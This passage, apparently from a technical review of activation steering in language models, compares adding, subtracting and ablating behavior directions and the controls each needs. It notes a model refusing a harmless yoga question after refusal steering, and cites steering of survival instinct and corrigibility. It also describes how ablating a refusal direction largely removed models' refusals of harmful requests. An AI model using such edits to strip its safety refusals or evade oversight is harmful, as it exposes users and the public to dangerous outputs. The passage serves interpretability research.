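In the worked example, a model saves the young group 60% of the time. A cue favoring the young raises this to 80%, so s(young) = ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98. A cue favoring the old raises the old group's share from 40% to 45%, so s(old) = 0.20. With the old as group B, the index is −0.66, so the model is much easier to push toward the young than toward the old.

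For steering, the index can use the gain in log-odds as s(B) and the loss as s(A), so a positive value means addition is stronger. In Llama 2 13B, the index for survival instinct is 0.56 without a prompt and 0.10 with the encouraging prompt. For hallucination, it is 0.39 without a prompt and 0.80 with the encouraging prompt.

The index comes out close to 1 or −1 whenever one push works and the other backfires, however small the effects are. For example, sycophancy without a prompt gets −0.98 from changes of only 3 and 7 points. So it's best to report the gain and loss together with the index.

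Among conditions where the model's baseline was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, Blandfort and colleagues found significant asymmetry in 44% for the group-saving task and 39% for BBQ, a test of social bias. Across all their conditions, the strength of the baseline preference explained about 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. Results from prompts alone cannot establish whether steering behaves similarly. If it does, correcting for the baseline would leave most of the asymmetry unexplained.

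Some cues had almost purely even effects, meaning that opposite cues shifted the model's choices in the same direction by similar amounts. In a small pilot on emergency triage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose patients arriving on foot over patients arriving by private ambulance 47% of the time. This rose to 81% when the model was told that the chief of emergency medicine preferred the patients on foot, and to 88% when it was told that the chief preferred the ambulance patients.

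### When a drop is only damage

An intervention can stop a model from showing a behavior either by suppressing the behavior or by damaging the model. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) includes a control that shows how serious this confound can be.

Birardi and Paulo had the small model Gemma-2-2B complete prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used a second network to break the model's computation into features, many of which stand for recognizable concepts such as Texas or Austin, and grouped the features by concept. To change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, for example, they suppressed the features for the original state, city and capital (a multiplier of −2) and amplified those for the new ones (a multiplier of 20). As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random features from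 each layer, drawn from outside the concept groups.

| Task | Concept features: original answer gone | New answer appears | Random features: original answer gone | New answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters' first names | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

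Random features removed the original answer in 74 to 88% of cases and almost never produced the new one. In three of the four tasks they removed it more often than the concept features did. Counting only removals would therefore make random features look better at suppressing an answer than the features that represent it.

When the researchers tuned the strength and chose the best combination of concept groups for each case, the new answer appeared in 19 to 78% of cases, depending on the task. Random features with tuned strengths produced it in at most 8% of cases. Birardi and Paulo explain that removing an answer only requires disrupting enough of the computation behind it, whereas producing a particular answer requires features that encode that answer. Removal is also an easier target because many outputs count as wrong, but only one counts as the specific new answer.

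These rates don't apply directly to behavior directions, because each intervention edits many features at once and amplifies some of them strongly. The amplification may have caused much of the damage. The experiment shows that suppression needs a control, but it doesn't measure how much damage subtracting a single direction causes.

The effect of damage on the score depends on the test. In free text, incoherent output contains fewer examples of almost any behavior, so damage increases the loss from subtraction and reduces the gain from addition. It therefore can't explain why addition is usually stronger in free text. In a test with two answers, a model too damaged to process the question should score near 0.5 if the answer letters are balanced. Subtracting the refusal direction lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.56, which could be partly due to damage. With the discouraging prompt, the score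 fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and damage alone would not take it below 0.5. The survival instinct score also moved away from 0.5, falling from 0.35 to 0.28.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison adds and subtracts the direction at the same coefficients, on the same inputs and from the same baseline. An average baseline near 0.5 is not enough, because individual questions can still be close to 0 or 1. When the answers are fixed, researchers should score each question by its log-odds. Free text has no equivalent score, so researchers should choose inputs on which the model shows a moderate amount of the behavior and test several coefficients.

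The quantity to report is the gain minus the loss (twice the even part), calculated for each question and then averaged. The per-question values show how many questions are lopsided in each direction and give a standard error for the average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the standard error is 0.04 with 50 questions and 0.013 with 500. Most of the gaps for Llama 2 13B are between 0.1 and 0.2 in probability, so 50 questions would be barely enough to detect the smaller ones.

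The control is a set of random directions of the same length as the behavior direction, added and subtracted at the same coefficients. Because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, adding and subtracting have the same effect on the score when averaged over many directions. This average estimates the effect of any change of that size, and removing it from the results for both signs leaves the part specific to the behavior. The correction may be too small if behavior directions disturb the model more than random ones do.

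## Subtraction compared with directional ablation

Researchers can weaken a behavior by subtracting its direction or by directional ablation, which sets the component along the direction to zero. The two edits can produce different results for the same direction, so the size of an asymmetry depends partly on which edit researchers compare with addition.

### What each edit does to a token

With c positive and u again the vector of length 1 along v, the edits are

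subtraction: h' = h − c v

ablation: h' = h − (h·u) u

Ablation removes the activation's entire component along u, which is h·u. Both edits leave the part of the activation perpendicular to u unchanged. Subtraction moves every activation by the same distance, while ablation moves each one by the size of its own component, so it barely changes an activation whose component is near zero.

In the toy example, v has length 6, and the component is 8 when the behavior is present and 2 when it is absent. The table adds two other starting points.

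| Component before | After subtracting v | Distance moved | After ablation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Subtraction overshoots zero on inputs that lack the behavior, while ablation sets the component along the direction to exactly zero. When that component starts out negative, as in the last row, ablation raises it, so it acts like a small addition on those tokens.

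Ablation also doesn't depend on the sign of u. Replacing u with −u leaves the formula unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. Relabeling corrigibility as incorrigibility therefore swaps addition and subtraction but has no effect on ablation. Full ablation has no coefficient, so researchers can't increase its strength when the effect is too weak.

Neither subtraction nor ablation reliably undoes the change that occurs inside a model when it shows a behavior on its own. Subtracting v cancels an earlier addition of v at the same layer, but a natural behavior comes with a different component along v at each token, so no single coefficient can return all of those tokens to where they would have been without it. Ablation doesn't cancel even an artificial addition. If adding v raises a component from 2 to 8, ablation sets it to 0 instead of returning it to 2. Ablation also erases differences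 between tokens that subtraction preserves, so tokens with components of 8 and 2 both end up at 0.

### One layer or every layer

Researchers often subtract a direction at one layer but ablate it at every layer and token position, because later layers can otherwise write the component back into the residual stream.

Suppose an activation has a component of 8 along v at layer 20, and a later layer adds 3. Subtracting v at layer 20 lowers the component to 2, so it ends at 5. Ablating only at layer 20 lowers it to 0, so it ends at 3. Only ablating at every layer keeps it at 0. If ablation at every layer suppresses the behavior more than subtraction at one layer does, the reason may be the number of layers edited rather than the formula.

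The simplest fair test is to apply each edit once, at the same layer. Subtracting v at every layer would not make the comparison fair, because the residual stream carries each subtraction forward. Ten subtractions would lower the component by 60 unless the layers in between compensated. Repeated ablation does not build up this way, because ablating a component that is already zero leaves it at zero.

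Ablating one vector at every layer also assumes the behavior has the same direction throughout the model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) computes separate directions to remove at each layer because the directions rotate with depth.

### Both edits on the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known use of ablation on a behavior direction. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference-of-means direction from harmless to harmful requests. Adding this direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablating the direction at every layer greatly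 reduced refusals of harmful requests.

This result has two limitations. The researchers computed many candidate directions and chose the one that worked best under both addition and ablation, so its success at both partly reflects that selection. The researchers acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal, because the two sets of examples differ in harmfulness.

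In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues also subtracted the direction at one layer. This lowered refusal about as much as ablation did, but it worsened the models' predictions of ordinary text more. The table below averages their results over the 13 models and gives the increase in cross-entropy.

| Text | Ablation | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.004 | 0.160 |
| Instructions with example answers | 0.010 | 0.093 |
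| The model's own unsteered answers to such instructions | 0.023 | 0.313 |

An increase of 0.313 means the geometric mean probability of the actual next token falls by about 27%, compared with 2% for ablation. On the models' own answers, the smallest increase from subtraction in any model (0.10) is larger than the largest from ablation (0.07). Subtraction's effect is less consistent on the example answers, where it slightly improved prediction in three of the 13 models.

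In the researchers' explanation, subtraction moves activations on harmful requests to where harmless ones normally lie, like the move from 8 to 2 in the toy example. On harmless requests, it pushes activations far outside their usual range, like the move from 2 to −4. Ablation moves harmless activations much less.

The difference in layers can't easily explain why subtraction did more damage, because ablation edited the model in many more places. But it makes the equal drop in refusal harder to interpret, since ablation at a single layer might have reduced refusal less than subtraction did. The appendix also tests subtraction only at the full length of the difference vector, and a smaller coefficient might have lowered refusal with less damage.

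### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers add a direction to test whether it is sufficient for a behavior. If the behavior then appears on inputs that don't normally produce it, increasing the component along that direction was enough to cause it. They ablate the direction to test whether it is necessary. If the behavior disappears, the model was relying on that component. Both conclusions hold only for the inputs tested, and the ablation test needs a control for general damage to the model.

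A direction can pass one of the two tests, subtraction or ablation, and fail the other. Suppose a model shows a behavior whenever x + y is more than 5, where x and y are the components of its activation along two directions. The x component is 1 on every input, while the y component is 8 on inputs that produce the behavior and 2 on inputs that don't.

- Adding 6 to x produces the behavior where it was absent, because 7 + 2 is more than 5.
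- Ablating x changes nothing, because 0 + 8 is still more than 5 and 0 + 2 is still less.
- Subtracting 6 from x removes the behavior, because −5 + 8 is only 3.

Here, x is sufficient but not necessary for the behavior, and the model's normal behavior depends entirely on y. For the opposite case, suppose the behavior requires both x and y to be above 5. Ablating x always removes the behavior, but adding to x has no effect when y is 5 or below.

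The example also shows why subtraction can't replace ablation as a test of necessity. Subtracting x suppressed the behavior even though x made no difference to when the model showed it. A large enough push in the negative direction can outweigh whatever normally causes a behavior. Successful subtraction therefore shows that a low component along the direction is enough to suppress the behavior, which is weaker than showing that the model needs the direction to produce it.

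### When a behavior has several directions

Two studies from 2026 found that adding a refusal direction can work well where ablating it does not. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different reasons for not complying, including safety, missing information, and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

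They tested addition on 200 prompts in three models. Without steering, the model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of the benign ones. Adding a direction raised the refusal rate on prompts that should be refused to at least 88% in 31 of 33 combinations of model and direction. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests. Refusals of benign prompts rose almost as much, so addition made the models refuse more often but not more selectively. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a short statement of confusion.

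On a shared pool of prompts that the models normally refuse, ablating the direction for a single type removed less than a quarter of the refusals in 27 of the 33 combinations. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types removed most of the refusals in every model. Joad and colleagues conclude that the types share one component and also have more specific ones. However, they report that ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals in their 200-prompt set, which is hard to reconcile with its small effect on the shared pool.

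Geometry alone would make ablation weaker than addition here. Suppose the model relies on a direction u₂, but researchers edit along u₁, and the cosine similarity between them is r. Adding an amount k of u₁ raises the component along u₂ by rk. Ablating u₁ from an activation whose only relevant component is k along u₂ first removes rk along u₁, which lowers the component along u₂ by r × rk = r²k. With r = 0.5 and k = 8:

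- addition along u₁ raises the component along u₂ by 4, and doubling the coefficient raises it by the full 8;
- ablation of u₁ lowers the component along u₂ by only 2, from 8 to 6, and there is no coefficient to increase.

With subtraction, as with addition, a larger coefficient can make up for a poorly aligned direction. Ablation has no coefficient to increase, so it needs a more accurate direction than either.

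If a behavior depends on several directions, researchers can ablate all of them at once. They first convert the directions into vectors q₁, …, qₖ that have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the same subspace. They then remove every component:

h' = h − (h·q₁) q₁ − … − (h·qₖ) qₖ

Without the conversion, the projection would count the same part of the activation twice where directions overlap. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* applies this edit to risk-taking at every layer and token position. It contrasts this plain projection with least-squares concept erasure, which also accounts for how activations vary across the data in order to remove a property from the whole distribution with as little change as possible.

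In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) used subspaces of one to five dimensions to find out how many directions refusal needs. They counted an edit as successful only if the answer was also coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough for both addition and ablation in the two small models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

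The result was different for general refusal, where the direction came from contrasting refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions. In Llama, the benefit of adding more directions leveled off after about three, but ablating even five had little effect. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a more complex geometry than safety refusal.

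The researchers did not test the two edits under the same conditions, though. They searched for the best layer and coefficient for addition, but by default they ablated only the middle third of the layers, so the final third could write the component back. Some ablation tests also included an explicit instruction to refuse everything, while the addition tests used ordinary harmless questions. These choices may explain part of the gap.

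### Comparisons outside refusal

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied both edits to a direction for asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Llama 3.3 70B did this on 42 of 100 prompts involving conflicts of values. The researchers computed the direction from half of the prompts and tested it on the other 50, where the baseline rate was 40%. They added or subtracted it at layer 40, where a typical activation has a length of about 12, so a coefficient of 12 moves an activation by roughly its own length.

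| Coefficient | Rate when adding | Rate when subtracting | Gain (points) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 16% | 10 | 24 |
| 6 | 60% | 4% | 20 | 36 |
| 12 | 86% | 0% | 46 | 40 |

Subtraction has the larger effect at 3 and 6, even though a baseline of 40% leaves more room above than below. At 12, subtraction reaches the floor and addition has the larger effect. With 50 prompts, a gap of 14 or 16 points is seven or eight prompts, so this is modest evidence that subtraction is stronger.

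Ablating the same direction at all 80 layers lowered the rate from 42% to 18% on these prompts. When the researchers swapped the two halves, the rate fell from 46% to 10%. Ablating a random direction changed most of the answers' wording but barely affected the rate, which was 38% in the first test and 46% after the swap, so general disruption doesn't explain the drop.

On the first half, ablation at every layer had about the same effect as subtracting 3 at a single layer, and subtracting 12 removed the clarifying questions that ablation left. These questions may not depend on the direction, in which case strong subtraction suppressed them by outweighing their cause, as in the example with x and y. They could also come from error in the estimated direction. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If each is the true direction plus independent noise of equal size,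 its similarity to the true direction is √0.82 ≈ 0.91, and ablation leaves about 18% of the component along the true direction.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, compared subtraction with directional ablation on grammar, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. To change a sentence from the present tense to the past, they added a past-tense direction. Two variants also removed the present-tense direction, either by subtracting it with the same coefficient or by ablating the activation's component along it. All three versions edit a single layer at the last token, so the number of layers is not a confound, but the researchers chose the best layer and coefficient separately for each version.

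Subtracting the old tense while adding the new one usually steered worse than adding the new one alone. The share of outputs that took the intended form without degenerating fell by 4% on average in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Steering either tense or aspect was also more likely to change the other (for example, a change of tense might also turn simple into progressive). Ablating the old tense instead avoided most of this drop and most of these side effects, but was not clearly better than addition alone. Klerings and colleagues suggest that full subtraction changes the residual stream too much. The coefficient needed to produce the new tense also sets how much of the old tense is subtracted, even when the activation contains less than that.

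Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction could both induce this misbehavior and remove it when ablated. This is evidence that the direction is both sufficient and necessary for the misbehavior, but it doesn't show how ablation compares with subtraction.

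### Edits between subtraction and ablation

Partial ablation removes only a fraction a of the component:

h' = h − a (h·u) u

With a = 0.5, components of 8 and 2 become 4 and 1. Reversing the sign gives scaling, h' = h + a (h·u) u, which strengthens any existing component along u. Scaling with a = 0.5 takes 8 to 12 and 2 to 3, makes negative components more negative, and leaves 0 at 0. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point out that scaling therefore can't induce an absent feature, whereas adding a fixed vector can.

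Glass and colleagues scaled a direction for brevity in five models and shortened the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. The test prompts already asked for a very brief summary, so the activations probably contained a brevity component to strengthen. In early trials, doubling the component at every layer (a = 1) produced degenerate text, so the researchers tuned the strength layer by layer.

Rotation changes the angle between an activation and the direction while preserving the activation's length. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue that the angle matters more than the length because many current models rescale each activation before a layer processes it. In the toy example, the rest of the activation has length 10, so an activation with a component of 8 along u is 51° from u, and one with a component of 2 is 79° from u. Ablation moves both to 90°. Subtracting v moves the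 second activation to 112°, and subtracting more cannot move it past 180°.

Rotation puts addition, subtraction and ablation on one scale. Rotating an activation to 90° removes its component along the behavior direction, as ablation does, but stretches the rest of the activation to keep the total length the same. Vu and Nguyen rotate within one fixed plane for the whole model, so their edit doesn't exactly reproduce ablation on each token. They tested refusal around the full circle and found high and low rates on opposite sides. Rotating every activation made two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent over a wide range of angles, but rotating only activations with a positive component along the direction largely prevented this.

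Herbster and colleagues also edit only some tokens. They fit a boundary between activations with and without a trait, and change only the activations on the unwanted side. One of their two edits moves the component to a target value, and the other reflects it across the boundary. They used both to restore honesty and compassion when system prompts told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. The table shows the edits reversed to suppress a trait in the toy example, with the boundary at 5 and the target at 2.

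| Edit | From 8 | From 6 | From 2 | From −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of v | 2 | 0 | −4 | −7 |
| Full ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial ablation, a = 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Target value | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Reflection | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

Reflection changes an activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so it barely affects borderline tokens. The target edit moves every token on the unwanted side to the same place. Both leave the components of 2 and −1 unchanged, so they avoid the overshoot that subtraction causes.

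In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, these two edits and a fixed addition all restored much of the lost honesty and compassion. The fixed addition lowered scores on three tests of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved general ability best. These experiments pushed the models toward a trait, so they don't directly measure the side effects of subtraction. But a fixed subtraction shares a weakness with the fixed addition, because it also moves tokens that need no correction.

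The target edit reduced Llama's general ability when the researchers steered it toward honesty. Activations on ordinary questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the edit changed many tokens that had nothing to do with dishonesty. Ablation has a similar problem if activations on ordinary text have a component along the ablated direction that is far from zero. Affine ablation, which *Centered Ablation* (2026) discusses, sets this component to its mean on harmless requests instead of to zero.

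## Where the model's default state lies

Several researchers explain the asymmetry by the model's default position along the direction. Adding the direction has little effect if the model starts near the end where the behavior is strong, and subtracting it has little effect if the model starts near the other end.

To make this precise, suppose the behavior depends only on the final component along u. Let z be the component in the default state, L the length of v, and F the function that gives the behavior score for each component. Then

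S(c) = F(z + cL)

gain − loss = F(z + cL) + F(z − cL) − 2F(z)

The difference is positive where F gets steeper as the component rises, and negative where F levels off. An S-shaped F gets steeper below its midpoint and levels off above it, so addition should have the stronger effect when the default is low, and subtraction when it is high.

For a score with a floor and a ceiling, this only restates the floor effect. The default state explains something more if the log-odds level off too. Suppose the log-odds of a behavior are −3 for any component up to 2, rise by 1 per unit until they reach 3 at a component of 8, and stay there. A shift of 3 units then has these effects on the log-odds:

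| Default component | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |

If the log-odds rose by 1 per unit everywhere, the gain and the loss would both be 3 from any default.

The explanation is also testable. If only the final component matters, two inputs that start at different components should show the same behavior once an edit moves them to the same component.

### Moving the zero point

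Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, developed an edit that can test this. Their method, affine concept editing, sets the component relative to a reference activation. The derivation starts by splitting an activation into the part at right angles to u, written h⊥, and the part along u:

h = h⊥ + (h·u) u

Plain ablation deletes the last term, which removes a behavior and does nothing else only if a component of zero means that the behavior is absent. Marshall and colleagues argue that this assumption is unjustified, because models show most behaviors to some degree by default and typical activations are far from the origin. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) had reported that activations are usually offset from the origin in a consistent direction. Subtracting this offset improved steering, although not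 at every layer.

The next step is to measure the activation from a reference point m instead of from the origin:

h = m + (h − m)⊥ + [(h − m)·u] u

The term in square brackets is the difference between the activation's component and the reference's component. Setting it to zero gives

h' = m + (h − m)⊥ = h − (h·u) u + (m·u) u

This is plain ablation plus a constant that restores the reference's component. If m is the zero vector, the constant is zero and only plain ablation remains. Anyone who removes a behavior with plain ablation has therefore chosen the origin as the reference, usually without saying so.

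The full method then adds a chosen amount of the behavior:

h' = h − (h·u) u + (m·u) u + c v

Marshall and colleagues require the edited activations to have the same mean component as the examples without the behavior when c = 0, and as the examples with it when c = 1. The first condition makes m the mean of the contrast set, and the second makes v the difference between the two means.

In the toy example, the contrast set has a mean component of 2 and the examples of the behavior have a mean of 8:

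| Edit | From 8 | From 2 | From −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of v | 2 | −4 | −9 |
| Plain ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain ablation, then addition of v | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Affine edit, c = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Affine edit, c = 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Plain ablation leaves the activation 2 units below its ordinary value, and adding v afterwards leaves it 2 units below the behavior's usual value. These errors are small only because the contrast set's mean is near zero. If the two means were 40 and 46, v would be the same vector, but plain ablation would move an ordinary activation by 40, nearly seven times the length of v, while the affine edit with c = 0 would not move it.

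Subtraction also has a mathematical justification, but a narrower one. *Representation Surgery* (2024) considers affine edits that change only the activations with a concept. It proves that the best such edit, in the least-squares sense, is to shift them by the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. In the toy example, this moves 8 to 2 and leaves an activation already at 2 unchanged. The proof does not cover subtracting v from every activation, which is what researchers usually do.

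### Evidence from Llama 3 and RWKV

Marshall and colleagues tested affine editing on refusal in ten models, at one layer near the middle of each. With ordinary addition in Llama 3 8B, the same coefficient produced very different refusal rates for two kinds of request. Affine editing brought the two rates much closer together, as the default-state explanation predicts.

The refusal rates for the two kinds of request came closest when c was slightly below 0 or slightly above 1. They agree more easily there because the model almost never refuses at one end and almost always refuses at the other. The rates differed in between, so refusal must also depend on something other than this component. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that the edit may not remove all the information about refusal. In their preliminary tests, a more sophisticated method of linear erasure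 did not make control more uniform and often made it worse.

Their other main result comes from a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that reads text by updating a running state instead of ordinary attention. Plain ablation made this model produce nonsense, mostly digits and fragments of words, while the affine edit produced coherent text. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was far too strong in this model, unlike in Llama 2. This would be expected if the model's ordinary activations have a component far from zero, as in the example with means of 40 and 46.

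### What ablation does at the last layer

*Centered Ablation* derives exactly how the choice of origin affects the output when the edit comes after the last layer. Only two steps remain at that point. The model rescales the activation to a standard length and then multiplies it by a matrix to get the token scores (the logits). With the fixed parts of both steps combined into one matrix M, and d as the number of coordinates in the activation, the scores are

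scores(h) = √d · M h / |h|

Ablation at strength s replaces h with h − s (h·u) u. Since multiplication by M is linear,

M h' = M h − s (h·u) M u

Dividing h·u by the length of h gives the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction, so

scores(h') = τ · [scores(h) − s √d · cos(h, u) · M u]

Here τ is a positive number that corrects for the change in length. It multiplies every score equally, so it does not change which token scores highest. The vector M u has one number per vocabulary item and is the same for every activation. Ablation at the last layer therefore subtracts a fixed set of token biases, and the cosine determines how strongly. This formula correctly predicted the first token after ablation on 96.1% of prompts across eight models.

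In the toy example, the cosine is 8/12.8 ≈ 0.62 with the behavior and 2/10.2 ≈ 0.20 without it. Ablation therefore applies almost a third as much bias to ordinary text as to text with the behavior.

Real last-layer activations have this problem because they share a large common component. Let m̂ be the vector of length 1 that points along the average ordinary activation. Each activation is then a m̂ + r, where a is its component along m̂ and r is at right angles to m̂. The cosine splits into two terms:

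cos(h, u) = (a/|h|) (m̂·u) + (r·u)/|h|

For ordinary text, a/|h| is close to 1 and the last term averages to zero, so the average cosine is close to m̂·u. If the behavior direction overlaps with the common component, ablation therefore changes the scores on ordinary text. Raising the strength can't fix this, because it increases the bias on ordinary text by the same factor.

*Centered Ablation* instead removes the common component from the direction:

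u' = u − (m̂·u) m̂, rescaled to length 1

Affine editing moves the zero point without changing the direction. Centering instead tilts the direction and leaves the zero point in place, which reduces the separation between the two sets of examples to a fraction √(1 − (m̂·u)²) of its original size. For refusal directions with a large overlap m̂·u, ablation changed fewer ordinary answers after centering.

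### Removing an emotion at the last layer

The same paper applies centering to happiness, sadness, anger and fear. For each emotion, the researchers compared stories that convey it without naming it with stories that convey the other three. The overlap with the common component was at most 0.37, so centering kept at least 93% of the separation. They then asked three models for stories whose main character feels the emotion, while ablating its centered direction. The results for happiness, sadness and fear were:

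| Strength | Change in the emotion's words | Change in stories judged to show the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24% | −3.6 points |
| 2 | −43% | −10.8 points |
| 3 | −60% | −19.2 points |

Ablation at strength s multiplies the component by 1 − s. Strength 1 therefore sets the component to zero, while strength 3 reverses its sign and doubles its size, so 8 becomes −16. Even at strength 3, the judged emotion fell by only 19 points, and the edit substantially changed 53 to 62% of answers to unrelated ordinary prompts.

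Ablating the anger direction changed how the stories expressed anger but removed little of it. The tokens it suppressed most were closing quotation marks, often after a question mark or exclamation point, because characters in the angry stories tended to shout. Ablation removed the shouted dialogue, but the anger then appeared in the narration. Even at triple strength, the share of stories judged angry fell by at most 5 percentage points in any of the three models.

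Centering already corrects for where ordinary text lies, so an uncorrected default cannot explain the weak suppression. The researchers' explanation is that a few tokens decide a refusal, while emotion is spread over the whole text. An edit after the last layer also can affect what earlier layers compute only through the words the model has already written. Ablation at a middle layer might therefore remove more of the emotion.

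### Room to move

The best-known version of the default-state explanation comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters along a refusal direction, one layer at a time. Steering had less effect in the larger models, but in all three, subtracting the direction had a larger maximum effect than adding it. They suggest that the base models start with a neutral level of refusal and that training from human feedback then pushes it close to its maximum, which would leave more room to subtract refusal than to add it.

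The three model sizes come from one family and answered the same questions, so they are not independent tests. Ali and colleagues also measured changes in probability, so the result could arise solely because a high baseline leaves little room for an increase. The figures from Panickssery and colleagues suggest that this ceiling effect is not the full explanation, at least in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the loss was also larger than the gain in log-odds (1.02 against 0.55).

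Neither study can show that training caused the asymmetry, because both steered only models that had already been trained this way. Steering the base models along the same direction would be a better test. If training moved the default, the base models should respond more evenly to adding and subtracting the direction. Ali and colleagues say their explanation needs tests on more behaviors.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested far more behaviors, but only with addition. They added vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and had a judge model rate each trait from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if its baseline score is at least 70 and the strongest addition raises it by no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. These traits gained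 an average of 3.8 and 2.4 points, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general traits such as sarcasm and hyperbole.

The baseline alone predicted whether about 90% of traits would count as natural or steerable. However, the baseline helps define these labels, and a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points. Zeng and colleagues did not test negative coefficients systematically. Their results fit the prediction that addition does little to a trait the model already shows, but do not establish whether subtraction does more.

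In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, the models started out corrigible, and steering moved them less toward corrigibility than away from it. This result is stronger evidence because the study's score, a difference between two logits, has no ceiling that could have limited the movement.

Experiments that move the default while keeping the direction fixed are more informative than comparisons between behaviors. An encouraging prompt made the effects of adding and subtracting the direction more equal for three of the seven Llama 2 behaviors, and an evil persona made addition much more effective in the study of task preferences. Both results fit the explanation. But a prompt also changes many other parts of the activation, so these results don't show that the component along the direction caused the changes.

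### Steering toward English

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found a consistent asymmetry in output language. At each layer, Srivastav computed the main directions along which activations vary and chose the one that best separated sentences in two languages. Srivastav then pushed output from English toward the other language, and from that language toward English, at many layers and strengths. The table shows the share of outputs that were mostly in the target language without heavy repetition.

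| Model and other language | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 1B, Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 9B, Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 8B, Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 12B, Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite 8B, Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2B, Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 1B, Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

Steering toward English worked more often in all eight settings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the refusal result, where moving away from the trained behavior was easier, because the experiments had different starting points. Ali and colleagues pushed in both directions from the same default, while Srivastav started each push from text in the opposite language. Srivastav's pushes could therefore move the score across almost its full range in either direction, so a limit on how far the score could move can't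 explain why steering toward English worked better.

The point at which the model switches languages could explain the asymmetry. Suppose English text has a component of 0, Chinese text has a component of 10, and the model switches at 7. Chinese text then needs a shift of only 3 to become English, while English text needs a shift of 7 to become Chinese.

An ablation experiment in Qwen 2B is consistent with this. While the model was writing Chinese, Srivastav set the component to its mean over both languages (5 in the example). At the last layer, this lowered the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, so the model mostly fell back to English when its activations were halfway between the two languages. The same edit in early and middle layers had little effect. Srivastav treats the result as evidence of a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs this direction to choose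 a language.

Part of the asymmetry could come from the scoring. The Chinese experiments score the share of Chinese characters, so any text without them can count as a success for English, while steering toward Chinese requires the model to produce a specific script. But in one test, adding a random vector of the same length left the share of Chinese characters at 87%, so disturbing the model was not enough to remove them. The Spanish experiments used a language classifier instead and showed the same asymmetry.

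Neither language had a consistent advantage in the Chinese–Spanish experiments, which suggests that the effect is specific to English. An obvious possible cause is that English dominates the training data. Researchers would have to compare models trained on different mixtures of languages to establish this.

### The default assistant persona

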